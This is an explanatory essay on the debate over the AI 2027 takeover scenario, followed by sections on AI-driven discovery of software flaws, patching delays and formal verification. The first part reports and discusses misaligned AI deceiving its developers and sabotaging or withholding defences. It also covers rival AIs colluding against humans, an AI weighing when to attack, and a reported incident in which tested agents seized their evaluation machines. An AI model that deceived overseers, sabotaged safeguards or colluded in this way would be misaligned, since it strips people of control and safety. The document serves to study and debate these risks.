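3. Consensus-1 does not control information so completely that nobody wants to do the work of defence.

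He thought local control could go either way, depending on what governments choose in the next few years. He was more hopeful about hacking, because he expected AI to help programmers remove flaws from critical software. He was also more hopeful about information, because people could use their own AI systems to check what they read.

At least two of these conditions fail in the race ending. AI systems run much of the military in both countries, and by 2030 Consensus-1 has captured government and the media. To show that people could survive, Buterin therefore has to show that they would not have given up so much control, and better filters do not help him show that.

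Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, reposted the essay on LessWrong, a discussion site where many AI safety researchers write, and answered it point by point. In the same thread, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, raised a problem with the third condition. He had not read the essay and was addressing the general hope that defensive AI will stay ahead. He asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of the delusions that some develop during long conversations with chatbots. He added that even after Covid, governments had not shut down risky virus experiments, let alone invested massively in defence.

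One missing product is weak evidence about defence in general, and Buterin could point to a Taiwanese phone app that checks messages for suspicious links and rumours. But Yudkowsky's examples concern what people bother to do, not what they can do. This matters because a disease with an R0 of 15 would still have an effective R of about 8 in a city that has the technology to protect 99% of its shared spaces but has fitted out only half of them.

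### Who would build the defences

Kokotajlo saw no contradiction between rapid medical progress and people being unable to defend themselves. He imagined that in 2028 the leading AI companies would buy, partner with or crush their competitors, although the race ending does not describe this. Amazing inventions would still arrive, but nearly all would come from the AI systems of OpenBrain and DeepCent. Buterin had suggested that people in such an advanced world might wear devices that make and inject treatments as soon as an infection starts. Kokotajlo replied that misaligned AI systems would sabotage these devices if they threatened the systems' plans.

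AI 2027 does include the second-strongest AI that Buterin describes. It belongs to DeepCent and is the only one that understands what Agent-5 is doing. But it is also misaligned, so it makes a deal with Agent-5 against the humans.

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, made the objection more general. In *AI 2027* all the defensive technology comes from AI, and all the best AI systems belong to one coalition. If some defence stood in the way of a takeover, those systems could fail to invent it or produce a poor version. He thought that having hundreds of AI companies might not solve this, because they would all train their systems with similar methods on similar data. He also doubted that rebutting individual attack plans helps, since a superintelligent AI would probably find a better plan than any person could.

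Demski's last point makes the AI's plan impossible to rule out, but it does not show that such a plan exists, because some tasks may be hard for any attacker, however clever. Demski's point does mean that stopping the particular attack in the story would not show that people were safe.

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could speed up its own development, thought sabotage would be harder to hide. OpenBrain's employees could ask an early system, Agent-1, for the 50 most promising ways to protect people, and ask human experts for their own list. If the experts listed a good idea that Agent-1 had left out, the employees would have some evidence that it was holding back, and they could train it not to. Davidson conceded that the company probably would not make this much effort.

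Kokotajlo replied by comparing the AI to OpenAI. Many people want the company to limit its power through better corporate governance, and outside experts could list the best ways to do so. He expected that OpenAI would be doing few or none of the things at the top of their list, and that few people would treat this as proof of bad intent. An AI could similarly fund many impressive safety projects while neglecting the few that would stop it.

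Lukas Finnveden, who has written about making deals with AI systems, thought the comparison depended on how much pressure people applied. A few campaign groups would have little effect on OpenAI, but the US government and most of civil society together would have a lot. If everyone at OpenBrain wanted good defences, their AI would be under the stronger kind of pressure. Kokotajlo accepted this. He had been imagining a company where the leaders trust the AI and only a few lower-level employees are worried.

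### What a six-month lead is worth

Kokotajlo agreed that people could foil any particular strategy, including a biological attack, if a rival company with a trustworthy AI prepared in time. He doubted that such a rival would exist, and he feared that one six months behind would lose anyway, because the stronger AI could think of a strategy the rival had missed or undermine its defences. He would be more hopeful if several US companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he expected that making an AI trustworthy would set a company back by more than that.

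Davidson answered that a six-month delay "seems fine", because both a takeover and a broad roll-out of physical equipment would take years. He concluded that people should be happier than Kokotajlo was about a world in which only one company learns to make trustworthy AI, and that they should oppose merging all the projects into one.

The value of a lead depends on what the leader is ahead in. In the story, the copies of Agent-5 do a century's worth of thinking in the first half of 2028, so a rival six months behind could be a century behind in ideas. Factories grow more slowly. The AI Futures Project puts the doubling time of a fully automatic robot economy at about a year, so a leader six months ahead would have about 1.4 times as many robots as its rival. If the doubling time were three months, the leader would have four times as many.

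Davidson's argument is therefore stronger for defences that depend mostly on labour and materials, such as filters. But a slow roll-out can also hurt the defenders. The attack comes about 30 months after the end of 2027, so a defender who starts six months late has about 24 months to prepare. That delay decides the outcome only if fitting out the buildings takes between 24 and 30 months. If the work takes 18 months, the defender finishes in time anyway, and if it takes four years, even a defender with no delay fails.

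Kokotajlo's worry is more convincing for weapons that depend on new ideas. Buterin himself left out two threats that AI 2027 projects for 2029, mirror-image bacteria and mosquito-sized killer drones, though he thought neither would bring a sudden, complete victory.

### Whether rival AI systems would restrain one another

Local control of defences helps only if the AI systems in charge remain independent. Finnveden warned that if there were several superintelligences and all were misaligned, they would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. He thought a government might well buy military AI from several companies, which could leave different units with different systems. But even systems developed separately could all be misaligned and join forces.

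Davidson asked why the AI systems would not make deals with people instead. He argued that a single AI that wanted to side with humans could expose all the others. Humans could also make more believable promises, because they have courts and laws that they intend to keep, while the AI systems would be planning to break the law and lie. He noted that the winners of revolutions often turn on one another.

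Finnveden favoured offering deals but did not expect them to prevent a takeover reliably. He thought it less than 50% likely that humans would credibly offer AI systems large shares of all future resources, even if doing so would save them. People might also be unable to judge which AI was telling the truth about the others once AIs became capable enough. Another commenter argued that a superintelligence could betray its human partners once they were no longer useful. Davidson granted that humans might be too incompetent to make the deals, but pointed out that an AI with modest wants might accept an offer from a few people.

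In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their evaluation, in what became known as the Hugging Face hack. Paul Christiano, a researcher on the OpenAI Foundation's board who was speaking only for himself, discussed it in lectures that November. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) describes the hack as following almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except mainly that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles or aim for complete control. The incident makes cooperation among AI systems more plausible, but the agents all came from one company, so it is little evidence of whether systems from rival companies would trust one another.

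### A messy war

Buterin thought a biological war with an advanced AI would be extremely dangerous even with good defences. He argued for the more modest goal of giving an attack a high chance of at least partly failing, so that an AI that already held a powerful position might choose not to attack.

If Consensus-1 values its present position at 90% of what complete control would bring, and expects a failed attack to leave it with nothing, it should attack only when it puts its chance of success above 90%. Consistent with this, Agent-5 decides against an open coup in 2027 because people could still shut it down. But an AI that grows stronger every month can also wait until its odds improve, as Consensus-1 does.

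Kokotajlo conceded that real events would probably be less tidy than the story, which he and his colleagues had kept short and simple. He could imagine "a messy war" instead of one decisive biological strike. But he thought the situation would still be grim if a company and the US government had come to trust a superintelligent AI that was deceiving them, since the AI would be more skilled than its opponents and in a stronger position.

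He agreed that Buterin's countermeasures might prevent a sudden total victory but doubted that they would prevent defeat. France might protect its power grid from hackers and still have to fight an enormous robot army from American and Chinese factories. This also weakens the deterrent. If Consensus-1 expects a failed first strike to leave it with 80% of the value of complete control, because it would probably win the longer war, it should attack whenever its chance of immediate success is above 50%. Deterrence therefore requires defenders who can survive and then either fight back or shut the AI down.

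### Armour or pursuit

In general, Buterin wanted more defences that "armor the sheep" and fewer that "hunt down all the wolves". Some writers think the only solution to dangerous inventions is a dominant power that watches everybody. He replied that a powerful AI could take over such a system and use it to attack, but would have a harder time turning millions of air filters against their owners.

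Kokotajlo said this might be the only one of Buterin's policy conclusions he disagreed with. He too would prefer armour where there was a choice. But societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because putting everyone in body armour would not be feasible. For superintelligence, he thought the best strategy was to make sure the most powerful AI systems at any time were trustworthy. Weaker misaligned systems might then be tolerable.

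The comparison with murder works better for a lone terrorist than for Consensus-1. Police can usually catch a murderer because the state is much stronger than any one criminal, and a single murder does not destroy the state, but nobody is strong enough to arrest the most powerful AI. Kokotajlo's strategy avoids that problem only if people get the strongest system right, and Buterin feared that they would have no fallback if they got it wrong.

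Even so, the two agreed on a good deal. Kokotajlo shared Buterin's worries about treating one dominant, well-behaved AI as the only path and about blanket hostility to open-source AI. Buterin wanted to slow down superintelligence, perhaps through a treaty on the most advanced hardware. Kokotajlo wanted international regulation, which he thought could work even though he believed offence generally beats defence with AI.

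### Which disagreements are about technology

Engineers and doctors could settle some of this dispute by measuring how far filters cut infections, how soon a test detects an unfamiliar virus and how quickly builders can fit out a city. Whether people can make an AI loyal, and detect when it is disloyal, is also a technical question.

The rest of the dispute is mostly about who holds power. One company might absorb its rivals, or several might remain closely matched. Generals might give control of their weapons to one AI or insist on several. The people in charge of an AI might trust it completely or keep testing it. Experiments on air filters cannot settle any of these questions. Whether AI systems would cooperate against humans depends on both their design and how many independent systems there are.

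Buterin and Kokotajlo were closer on the biological question than the thread suggests. Kokotajlo accepted that a capable rival could stop any particular attack, and Buterin accepted that defence is unrealistic where one party gets very far ahead. They mainly disagreed about whether someone would get that far ahead, and how much people could do to prevent it.

### The argument in 2026

Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own version of *AI 2027*, showing who would build the defences and when. He predicted that Buterin would struggle with the dates, because nobody could build the necessary AI advisers until 2028, and by then OpenBrain's AI might already be undermining anyone who tried. At least one reader, Shanzson, took up the idea in *Shanzson AI 2027 Timeline*.

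In July 2026 Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, a scenario that is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In an interview, Kokotajlo discusses how the two countries might reach such an agreement (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). The delay would give defenders far longer to install equipment than the 30 months in the race ending, but the plan relies on governments to provide that time.

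That autumn Buterin argued with Alexander about what to do if governments do not act. Alexander had criticised the view that safety-minded companies and employees must stop building dangerous AI even if others continue. Mowshowitz explains in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that Alexander prefers a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but expects it to fail in many cases. So he wants to preserve a fallback, Plan C, in which safety-minded companies build powerful AI first and use their lead to make it safer.

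In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) replied that Plan C, despite its careful tone, was functionally the same as openly nationalistic plans to win the race. Both depend on good people reaching dangerous power before bad people do. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), he warned that if several laboratories followed such a strategy, each could see the others as a threat. This resembles the security dilemma Jervis described between states. Buterin instead proposed public access to AI models, defences spread among many parties, cryptographic checks and cross-border oversight.

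Alexander replied that a pause was still his first choice. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a passage from the reply, where he added that his second choice was for the most safety-minded companies to arrange a pause among themselves. Part of the disagreement is therefore about the fallback. A lead gives a careful company time to study its AI, but it also creates the gap between leader and followers that Buterin considers most dangerous for defence.

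Ramez Naam, a technologist who favours many competing AI systems, says in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026) that he would reconsider his position if he believed one AI model by itself could pose a serious risk of extinction. The race ending depicts how this could happen, but a story can't show how likely it is.

In 2025 Kokotajlo and Buterin agreed that defence has a better chance if superintelligence takes longer to arrive. By November 2026, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #194*, Kokotajlo's baseline forecast was an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, during 2027. Mowshowitz thought many people had changed their forecasts too much after new evidence about the speed of AI research, and advised readers to also prepare for a fairly normal world in 2029. If the intelligence explosion does happen in 2027, defenders will have to rely mostly on the filters, tests and vaccines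 they already have.

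## Finding and fixing software flaws with AI, 2025 and 2026

Buterin's filters and sensors would be little use against a hostile AI that could hack them and switch them off, so his case against *AI 2027* also depends on computer security. In *My response to AI 2027*, he wrote that the "endgame" of cybersecurity strongly favours defence. Many security professionals are more pessimistic and think the best anyone can do is fix flaws quickly as they are found, while governments collect undisclosed flaws to deter attackers.

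Buterin's argument depends on developers searching their code before attackers do. Developers of large programs already run automatic checks on each change before release. If good AI tools for finding flaws are available to everyone, developers can add them to those checks and remove the flaws before an attacker sees the program. Buterin accepted that, in the short term, an attacker who alone had such a tool would find many flaws.

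He also granted two exceptions. The first is flaws that arise because human intentions are complicated, which makes it hard to work out what the program ought to do. A hospital's record system might let every doctor open every file, as its programmers planned, when patients expected only their own doctors to see them. The second is software that does not have to be secure, where he expected companies to use AI to write more features rather than safer ones. He thought neither exception applied to the systems that keep people alive, although he also wanted better checks on the computer chips they run on.

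Buterin's evidence was thin. He cited a decline in flaws per thousand lines of code, but the trend came from a survey that an AI research tool had compiled, and it assumed that programmers use the best available techniques, which most do not. He also argued that if the 100 million copies of a superintelligence described in *AI 2027*, thinking at 2,400 times human speed, could not write secure code, they would not be as powerful as the story supposes. That is a fair reply to the story, but it is little evidence about the tools that defenders have now.

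The second exception may also matter more than he allowed, because an intruder can enter through an unimportant program and move on to an important one. Some attacks need no flaw in the important system, so fixing its flaws would not stop them. In 2026 criminals took over a bank customer's email account and made fake phone calls to get the bank to transfer $1.5 million. Staff stopped the transfer with the help of an AI model.

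Buterin's claim holds only if AI finds nearly all the serious flaws in important software, developers fix them, and owners install the fixes before attackers can use the flaws. Since he wrote, companies and governments have tried all three steps on a large scale.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, ran a two-year competition called the AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. The organisers planted flaws in 54 million lines of code from real software. The seven teams in the final built systems that had to find the flaws and write patches (code changes that remove them) without human help.

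According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven systems in the final together found 54 of 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). The news site CyberScoop reported lower figures, 77% and 61%, because the organisers first counted 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number. In the semi-final a year earlier, the teams found 37% and patched 25%. The average patch took 45 minutes, and the average task cost about $152.

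These results combine all seven systems, so an owner who ran only one would probably have found fewer flaws. The teams found 11 flaws that they did not patch, and an attacker running the same seven systems would have known about all 11. An attacker whose search was equally good but independent would do better. In the 100-flaw example, if that attacker found 86% of the flaws and the defender fixed 68%, the attacker would have about 28 left to use.

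The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. Twelve were in Java programs, and the teams patched 11 of those. The other six were in C, an older language common in operating systems and equipment, and the teams patched none of them. Six is a small sample, and the teams did about equally well in both languages on the planted flaws. But real flaws are the better guide to ordinary work, because organisers can only plant flaws they already understand.

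### Mythos Preview and its rivals

In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, started Project Glasswing, a programme that gave about 50 organisations access to an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, so that they could search their own software for flaws before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026), published in May, that the partners had already found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 flaws in its main systems, 400 of them serious, and its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do.

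The fullest account from a defender is Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. In 2025, Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security flaws a month in its Firefox browser. In April 2026 it fixed 423. Anthropic's Mythos Preview found 271 of these, all fixed in Firefox 150, and Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity. Some had been in the browser for 15 or 20 years. An earlier Claude model had found 22 flaws in Firefox 148, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*.

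Mozilla had tried AI on its code before but gave up because of too many false alarms. Then the models improved, and Mozilla's engineers built a system in which the AI had to write and run a test that reproduced a suspected flaw before a person spent time on it. They also built software to remove duplicate reports and track each flaw until the fix shipped. Even so, the work took long days, and more than 100 people contributed code.

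Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, drew a conclusion close to Buterin's. He said that the defects are "finite" and that defenders can "finally find them all". His engineers wrote more cautiously that they had not yet found every hidden flaw. They planned to start scanning each change as programmers add it, which is the step Buterin's endgame requires.

The engineers also noticed in the records of failed attempts that the AI had repeatedly tried one route from the part of the browser that handles web pages into the more privileged part that controls it. These attempts failed because Mozilla had already changed the design of the privileged part. A design change can therefore block flaws that nobody has found yet, which searching cannot do.

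OpenAI began similar work and reported in *Daybreak* (2026) that its security tool had scanned more than 30,000 codebases since March. Human reviewers had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, and OpenAI's system had automatically judged another 500,000 or more to be fixed. The smaller number is more reliable because people checked it.

Two cases in OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) are closest to the future Buterin describes. OpenAI reported five exploitable flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser, and Google fixed three of them within days of introducing them. OpenAI also found a flaw in Firefox, which Mozilla patched two days before a hacking contest in Berlin. Five of the six teams that had entered to attack Firefox then withdrew, which suggests that several of them had been relying on that flaw and that the one patch blocked their attacks.

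### How the people who fix software coped

Much of the world's important software is open source, meaning that anyone can read and reuse its code. The maintainers who look after it are often volunteers. OpenAI cited a Linux Foundation and Harvard study of widely used open-source projects. In 94% of them, fewer than ten developers had written more than 90% of the code added in a year.

Anthropic searched more than 1,000 of these projects itself and tracks what happens to the findings on a public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a May post to a mailing list for security engineers, copies the first set of figures, so they can be compared with November's.

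| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws the models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws that maintainers had patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported flaws not yet patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the number without one tripled. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even with no new reports.

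The real position is probably better. Developers normally have 90 days to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it, and many of the reports were recent. Some projects fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic may miss those fixes. Some of the 4,458 are also not real. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports to maintainers without an independent check, and warns that these may include false alarms.

A backlog of suspected flaws builds up before maintainers hear about them. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the dashboard's top figure, 37,966, counts every suspected flaw before anyone has checked it. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009 as real, but had passed on only 1,862 of the confirmed flaws to maintainers. Anthropic calls human review the step that limits the pace.

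Anthropic reported in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time. In response, it set aside $35 million in credits in August for work on open-source security, including patching (The Next Web, 2026). In October it launched a scanner that maintainers can choose to use on their own projects. The scanner saves Anthropic's reviewers time but leaves maintainers to sort real flaws from false ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) puts the number of unchecked reports that maintainers had asked for at nearly 5,000, well above the dashboard's figure.

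Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells data about software flaws, gives the harshest assessment. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counts only 217 fixes, 15 of them since early September, and calls the result a failure. He also found that attackers had used just two of the 442 published flaws he could trace to Anthropic.

*Glasswing* (2026), an article on the German AI site KIberblick, checked Garrity's figures against the dashboard. Garrity had used the number of findings marked "fixed" in Anthropic's detailed ledger, whereas the 629 includes every reported flaw for which a maintainer has released a fix, whether or not the maintainer replied. The larger number is the better measure of what defenders achieved. But KIberblick agreed with part of the criticism. Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of findings are real covers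 only the 17% that outside firms reviewed, and it counts as real both duplicates and flaws that maintainers decide not to fix. KIberblick has an interest too, since it runs a small flaw-finding service. It reported 120 flaws in 15 projects after checking each one, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them.

More than 1,650 of the 7,349 entries in Anthropic's ledger are duplicates. Garrity counts this against the project, because someone else had time to find and fix the same flaw while the report waited. The duplicates are more encouraging for defence as a whole if other defenders found the flaws first. But an attacker with similar tools could also find a flaw that two defenders found within a few months.

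The low number of attacks is also hard to interpret. Most of the flaws may not be worth an attacker's trouble, or defenders may have fixed the dangerous ones in time. Undetected attacks would not appear in the count.

Checking these reports takes up maintainers' time. In May, Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a data-transfer tool that billions of devices use, spent hours on five flaws that Mythos Preview had "confirmed" and was left with one, of low severity. VulnCheck reports that of 34 later findings from Anthropic, curl rejected 19, confirmed six as low severity and had nine still to assess. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) announced that from 26 October the project would handle reports of low or medium severity in public, because it could no longer manage the "avalanche" in private.

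Yet people were finding real problems in curl. Stenberg (2026) wrote that the month's release fixed 22 flaws. One was of high severity, a rating the project had given to only two published flaws since 2021. Programmers have examined curl's code closely for years, so false alarms probably make up a larger share of its reports than they would for a neglected program. The avalanche of reports therefore takes up a great deal of the most careful projects' time for modest gains. Searching neglected projects would find more flaws, but they often have nobody to read the reports.

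In OpenAI's programme for open-source maintainers, paid engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits worked on 19 projects. They reviewed every finding themselves before passing it on, and often wrote the patch. They found hundreds of flaws, and maintainers accepted dozens of patches in the first weeks. This is slower than sending maintainers every finding unreviewed, but it addresses the shortage of people to do this work, which Anthropic and OpenAI both describe.

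### From a patch to a protected machine

A patch doesn't protect a machine until the owner installs it. Patches for open-source software often go through another step first, because companies such as Red Hat distribute their own adapted versions of the code and have to test and release the patch for those versions.

A flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most internet servers, shows how long this can take. An Anthropic employee reported the flaw, which an attacker could exploit remotely without logging in. A researcher counted about 2.1 million servers with the relevant feature switched on. Linux developers released a four-line fix in mid-October 2026. But on 31 October, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), Ubuntu and Red Hat, two of the largest distributors, still listed their versions as vulnerable, so the owners of servers running those versions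 had no fix to install yet.

A simple model shows what such delays cost. Suppose that each day the owners of one in thirty of the remaining unpatched machines install the patch. The average delay is then 30 days, and the share still unpatched after t days is:

unpatched share = exp(−t/30)

An exploit is a working method of using a flaw. If defenders take 30 days on average to install a patch, 97% of machines are still unpatched one day after its release, and 37% are after 30 days. The share of machines still unpatched when an exploit is ready depends only on the ratio of the time taken to build it to the average installation delay. If AI shortens the time to build an exploit from 30 days to one, defenders have to cut their average installation delay from 30 days to one to keep that share at 37%.

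The model treats all owners alike, but real owners differ. If 80% of machines updated themselves with an average delay of 5 days, and the owners of the other 20% took 130 days on average, the overall average would still be 30 days.

| Days from patch to exploit | Unpatched if all owners are alike | Unpatched with fast and slow owners |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 85% |
| 7 | 79% | 39% |
| 30 | 37% | 16% |
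| 90 | 5% | 10% |
| 180 | 0.2% | 5% |

When some owners patch quickly and others slowly, most machines are safer after a week than the simple model predicts. But nearly all the machines still exposed after 30 days belong to slow owners, and after six months about 20 times as many machines are exposed as the simple model predicts. The average delay can therefore look acceptable while a particular group, such as hospitals, stays open to attack for months.

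Nobody has good figures for all of these delays. In an interview for TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* (2026), Gunnar Hellekson, a vice-president at Red Hat, estimated that the largest US companies take more than 40 days on average to patch a critical flaw. With a 40-day average, 47% of machines would still be unpatched when an exploit that takes 30 days is ready. Hellekson also said that, by some measures, exploitation now comes an average of seven days before anyone announces the flaw. If so, every machine is typically exposed to the first attack, however quickly patches are installed. But an average like that can include only flaws that attackers exploit, which are a small minority. Red Hat also sells help with this problem.

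Attackers need less and less time to exploit flaws that defenders find first. Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* (June 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working exploits within hours, at about $2,000 each. Some attackers may not have to wait for disclosure. Developers often agree to keep a flaw secret until a fix is ready, which is called an embargo. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can work out a flaw from public clues, so embargoes protect less than they used to and projects have to release fixes faster.

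The offence-defence balance compares costs, but an owner can't judge from the cost ratio for one flaw whether protection is worthwhile. Suppose an engineer spends $1,600 of working time on a patch and 10,000 organisations each spend $50 of staff time installing it. Defence then costs about $500,000, some 250 times the $2,000 for the exploit, which makes the field look heavily offence-dominant. Defending is still a good bargain for each organisation, which pays $50 to avoid a break-in that could cost it thousands. Automatic updates also remove most of the cost of defence, and the attacker has further expenses after building the exploit.

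The volume of patches is itself a burden. Anthropic reported in May that a recent release from Palo Alto Networks, which makes security equipment, had more than five times as many patches as usual. If 50 updates arrive each month and a hospital's technicians can test and install only ten, their backlog grows by 40 a month.

### Contests and simulated attacks

Search campaigns show how many flaws defenders can remove, but not how well defenders would do against an attacker with the same tools. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) put AI agents on both sides of 23 live hacking contests. The agents patched their own system 54.3% of the time and broke into the opponent's 28.3% of the time.

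That apparent lead for defence counts a patch as a success even if the system stops working properly. When the researchers also required the system to stay available, the defenders' rate fell to 23.9%. When they required the defenders to prevent every intrusion as well, it fell to 15.2%. Neither figure differed from the attackers' 28.3% by more than chance could explain, although with so few contests only a large difference would have shown up. The stricter rules are closer to the conditions facing a power company or a hospital, which cannot protect itself by switching off machines that customers or patients need. The researchers also develop the agents they tested.

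The UK government's AI Security Institute uses cyber ranges, simulated networks where an attack takes many steps, to test only the attacking side. Anthropic reported in May that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's ranges from start to finish. One of them has 32 steps.

A small improvement in a model can have a large effect on its chance of completing a long attack. If an attack has 32 steps and each must succeed at the first attempt, a model that succeeds at 90% of steps completes the whole attack only 3% of the time, while a model that succeeds at 98% completes it 52% of the time. A real attacker can usually try again, which raises both figures.

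The same arithmetic helps a defender who is watching the network. If staff or software have only a 5% chance of noticing the intruder at each step, they will notice the intruder at some point 81% of the time. A simulated attack shows what a model can do when given the chance, but not how it would fare against alert defenders. AI agents did break into a real company's systems in July 2026, when they hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

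### The case for each side

People who expect defence to win can point to advantages that only a program's owner has. Its developers can search the code before anyone else sees it, they understand what it is meant to do, and a single patch can protect every user. Attackers often need several flaws to succeed. Mozilla explains that one serious flaw is usually not enough to take over Firefox, because the browser keeps web pages apart from the rest of the computer. A company that builds a powerful model can also offer it to defenders first.

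That head start may be short. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published in June, Anthropic expected many other AI developers to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without adequate safeguards. It added about 150 organisations, including suppliers of power, water and health care, to the original 50, but estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the best tools. Seven months into the programme, maintainers had patched one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

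The argument that AI favours attackers is largely that they face fewer constraints than defenders. They can choose the easiest target. A false alarm uses some of an attacker's computing time but takes up a maintainer's evening. Attackers also do not have to keep anybody's system running or persuade thousands of strangers to install a fix. *The dual use gap*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, adds that even if AI improves defence faster than attack, small organisations, local governments and volunteer maintainers may lack the tools or staff to benefit.

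OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel in October 2026 gives some support to both sides. According to Hackaday, an unreleased model found 2,300 possible flaws and reproduced 1,700 of them for about $1.2 million, or some $700 per reproduced flaw. No volunteer project could afford that, though a large company or a government could many times over. During the ten days of the search, other programmers patched more than 100 flaws of the same general kind, so human and AI defenders were already making progress, but on only a small share of the flaws. OpenAI warned that, for now, someone with enough resources and an ordinary account on an unpatched Linux system effectively has complete control of it.

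These searches also test Buterin's claim. If serious flaws are finite and programmers add fewer than they remove, each new model should eventually find fewer flaws in the same program than the last one did. In Firefox, a better model found about 12 times as many flaws in April 2026 as its predecessor had found earlier that year. This is the expected result in the early stage, as in the 100-flaw example, when searching is improving quickly and most flaws are still there. The evidence so far fits the first half of Buterin's story. Evidence for the second half would be a program in which a much better model looks hard and finds almost nothing, and none of these campaigns has reported one.

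Another way to reach his endgame would be to prove mathematically that a program has no flaws of a certain kind, instead of searching for them one at a time.

### Who gains first

The gains come soonest where one organisation owns the code, pays people to fix it and can send updates directly to users. Firefox meets all three conditions, as do other browsers, phones and large online services. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a security tool for businesses, its customers patched more than 2,100 flaws. Over a longer period, open-source maintainers patched 97 of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic says much of this gap exists because businesses can fix their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

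Small organisations do not necessarily get fixes later than large ones. A shop that keeps its accounts with an online service receives every fix as soon as the service's engineers make it, without doing anything. A hospital with hundreds of specialist machines is worse off, even with a larger budget and its own technicians, because it may need the manufacturer's approval for each change and cannot easily take a scanner out of use.

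Old equipment is the hardest case. The manufacturer may have closed or stopped supporting the product, so nobody is responsible for writing a patch. Abandoned open-source projects have the same problem. Some companies now offer to help. Red Hat and IBM announced a $5 billion project with 20,000 engineers to find flaws and distribute tested patches, and the software company Chainguard promised $50 million and 100 engineers to act as a maintainer of last resort. ARPA-H, the US health research agency, joined DARPA's challenge because of the risk to hospitals, according to its *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*. The two agencies added $1.4 million in prizes for teams that fit their systems into critical infrastructure.

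Anthropic recommends protecting machines that cannot be patched quickly with precautions that do not depend on any one patch, such as safer default settings, two-factor authentication and detailed logs of network activity. Owners can also keep old equipment off the internet.

Faster discovery can make matters worse for these owners before it makes them better. Suppose ten serious flaws in a machine's software become public each month, each with a patch. A machine that installs patches after five days on average has fewer than two known flaws open at any time, and one that takes 130 days has about 43. If AI triples the rate of discovery, the fast machine has five open flaws and the slow one has 130. Both numbers fall once searchers have found the old flaws, but the slow machine takes months longer to recover.

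## Software proved correct: from the seL4 kernel to AI-written proofs

Developers can't be sure they have found every flaw in a program, however well they search. Formal verification aims to provide that assurance through a machine-checked mathematical proof that the program meets a written specification, whatever input it receives. Buterin's claim that defence eventually wins in computer security would be stronger if important programs had such proofs, because even a superintelligent attacker cannot exploit a flaw that does not exist.

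### From specification to proof

Verification has four parts. The specification states precisely what the program must do. The program is ordinary code. The proof is a chain of logical steps showing that the code always does what the specification requires. The checker is a small piece of software that confirms that each step follows the rules of logic.

Suppose a bank needs a function, withdraw(balance, amount), that returns a customer's new balance. Its programmers write a specification for any starting balance of zero or more:

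1. The new balance is never below zero.
2. If the amount is no larger than the balance, the new balance is the old one minus the amount. Otherwise the balance stays the same.

They then write the program: if amount ≤ balance, return balance − amount; otherwise, return balance.

The proof has two cases. If amount ≤ balance, the program returns balance − amount, as rule 2 requires, and the result cannot be below zero. Otherwise it returns the old balance, which was already zero or more. There are no other cases, so the program meets its specification for every pair of whole numbers. Testing could not establish this, because even if each number had to fit in 64 bits, a computer trying a billion pairs a second would need about 10²² years to try them all.

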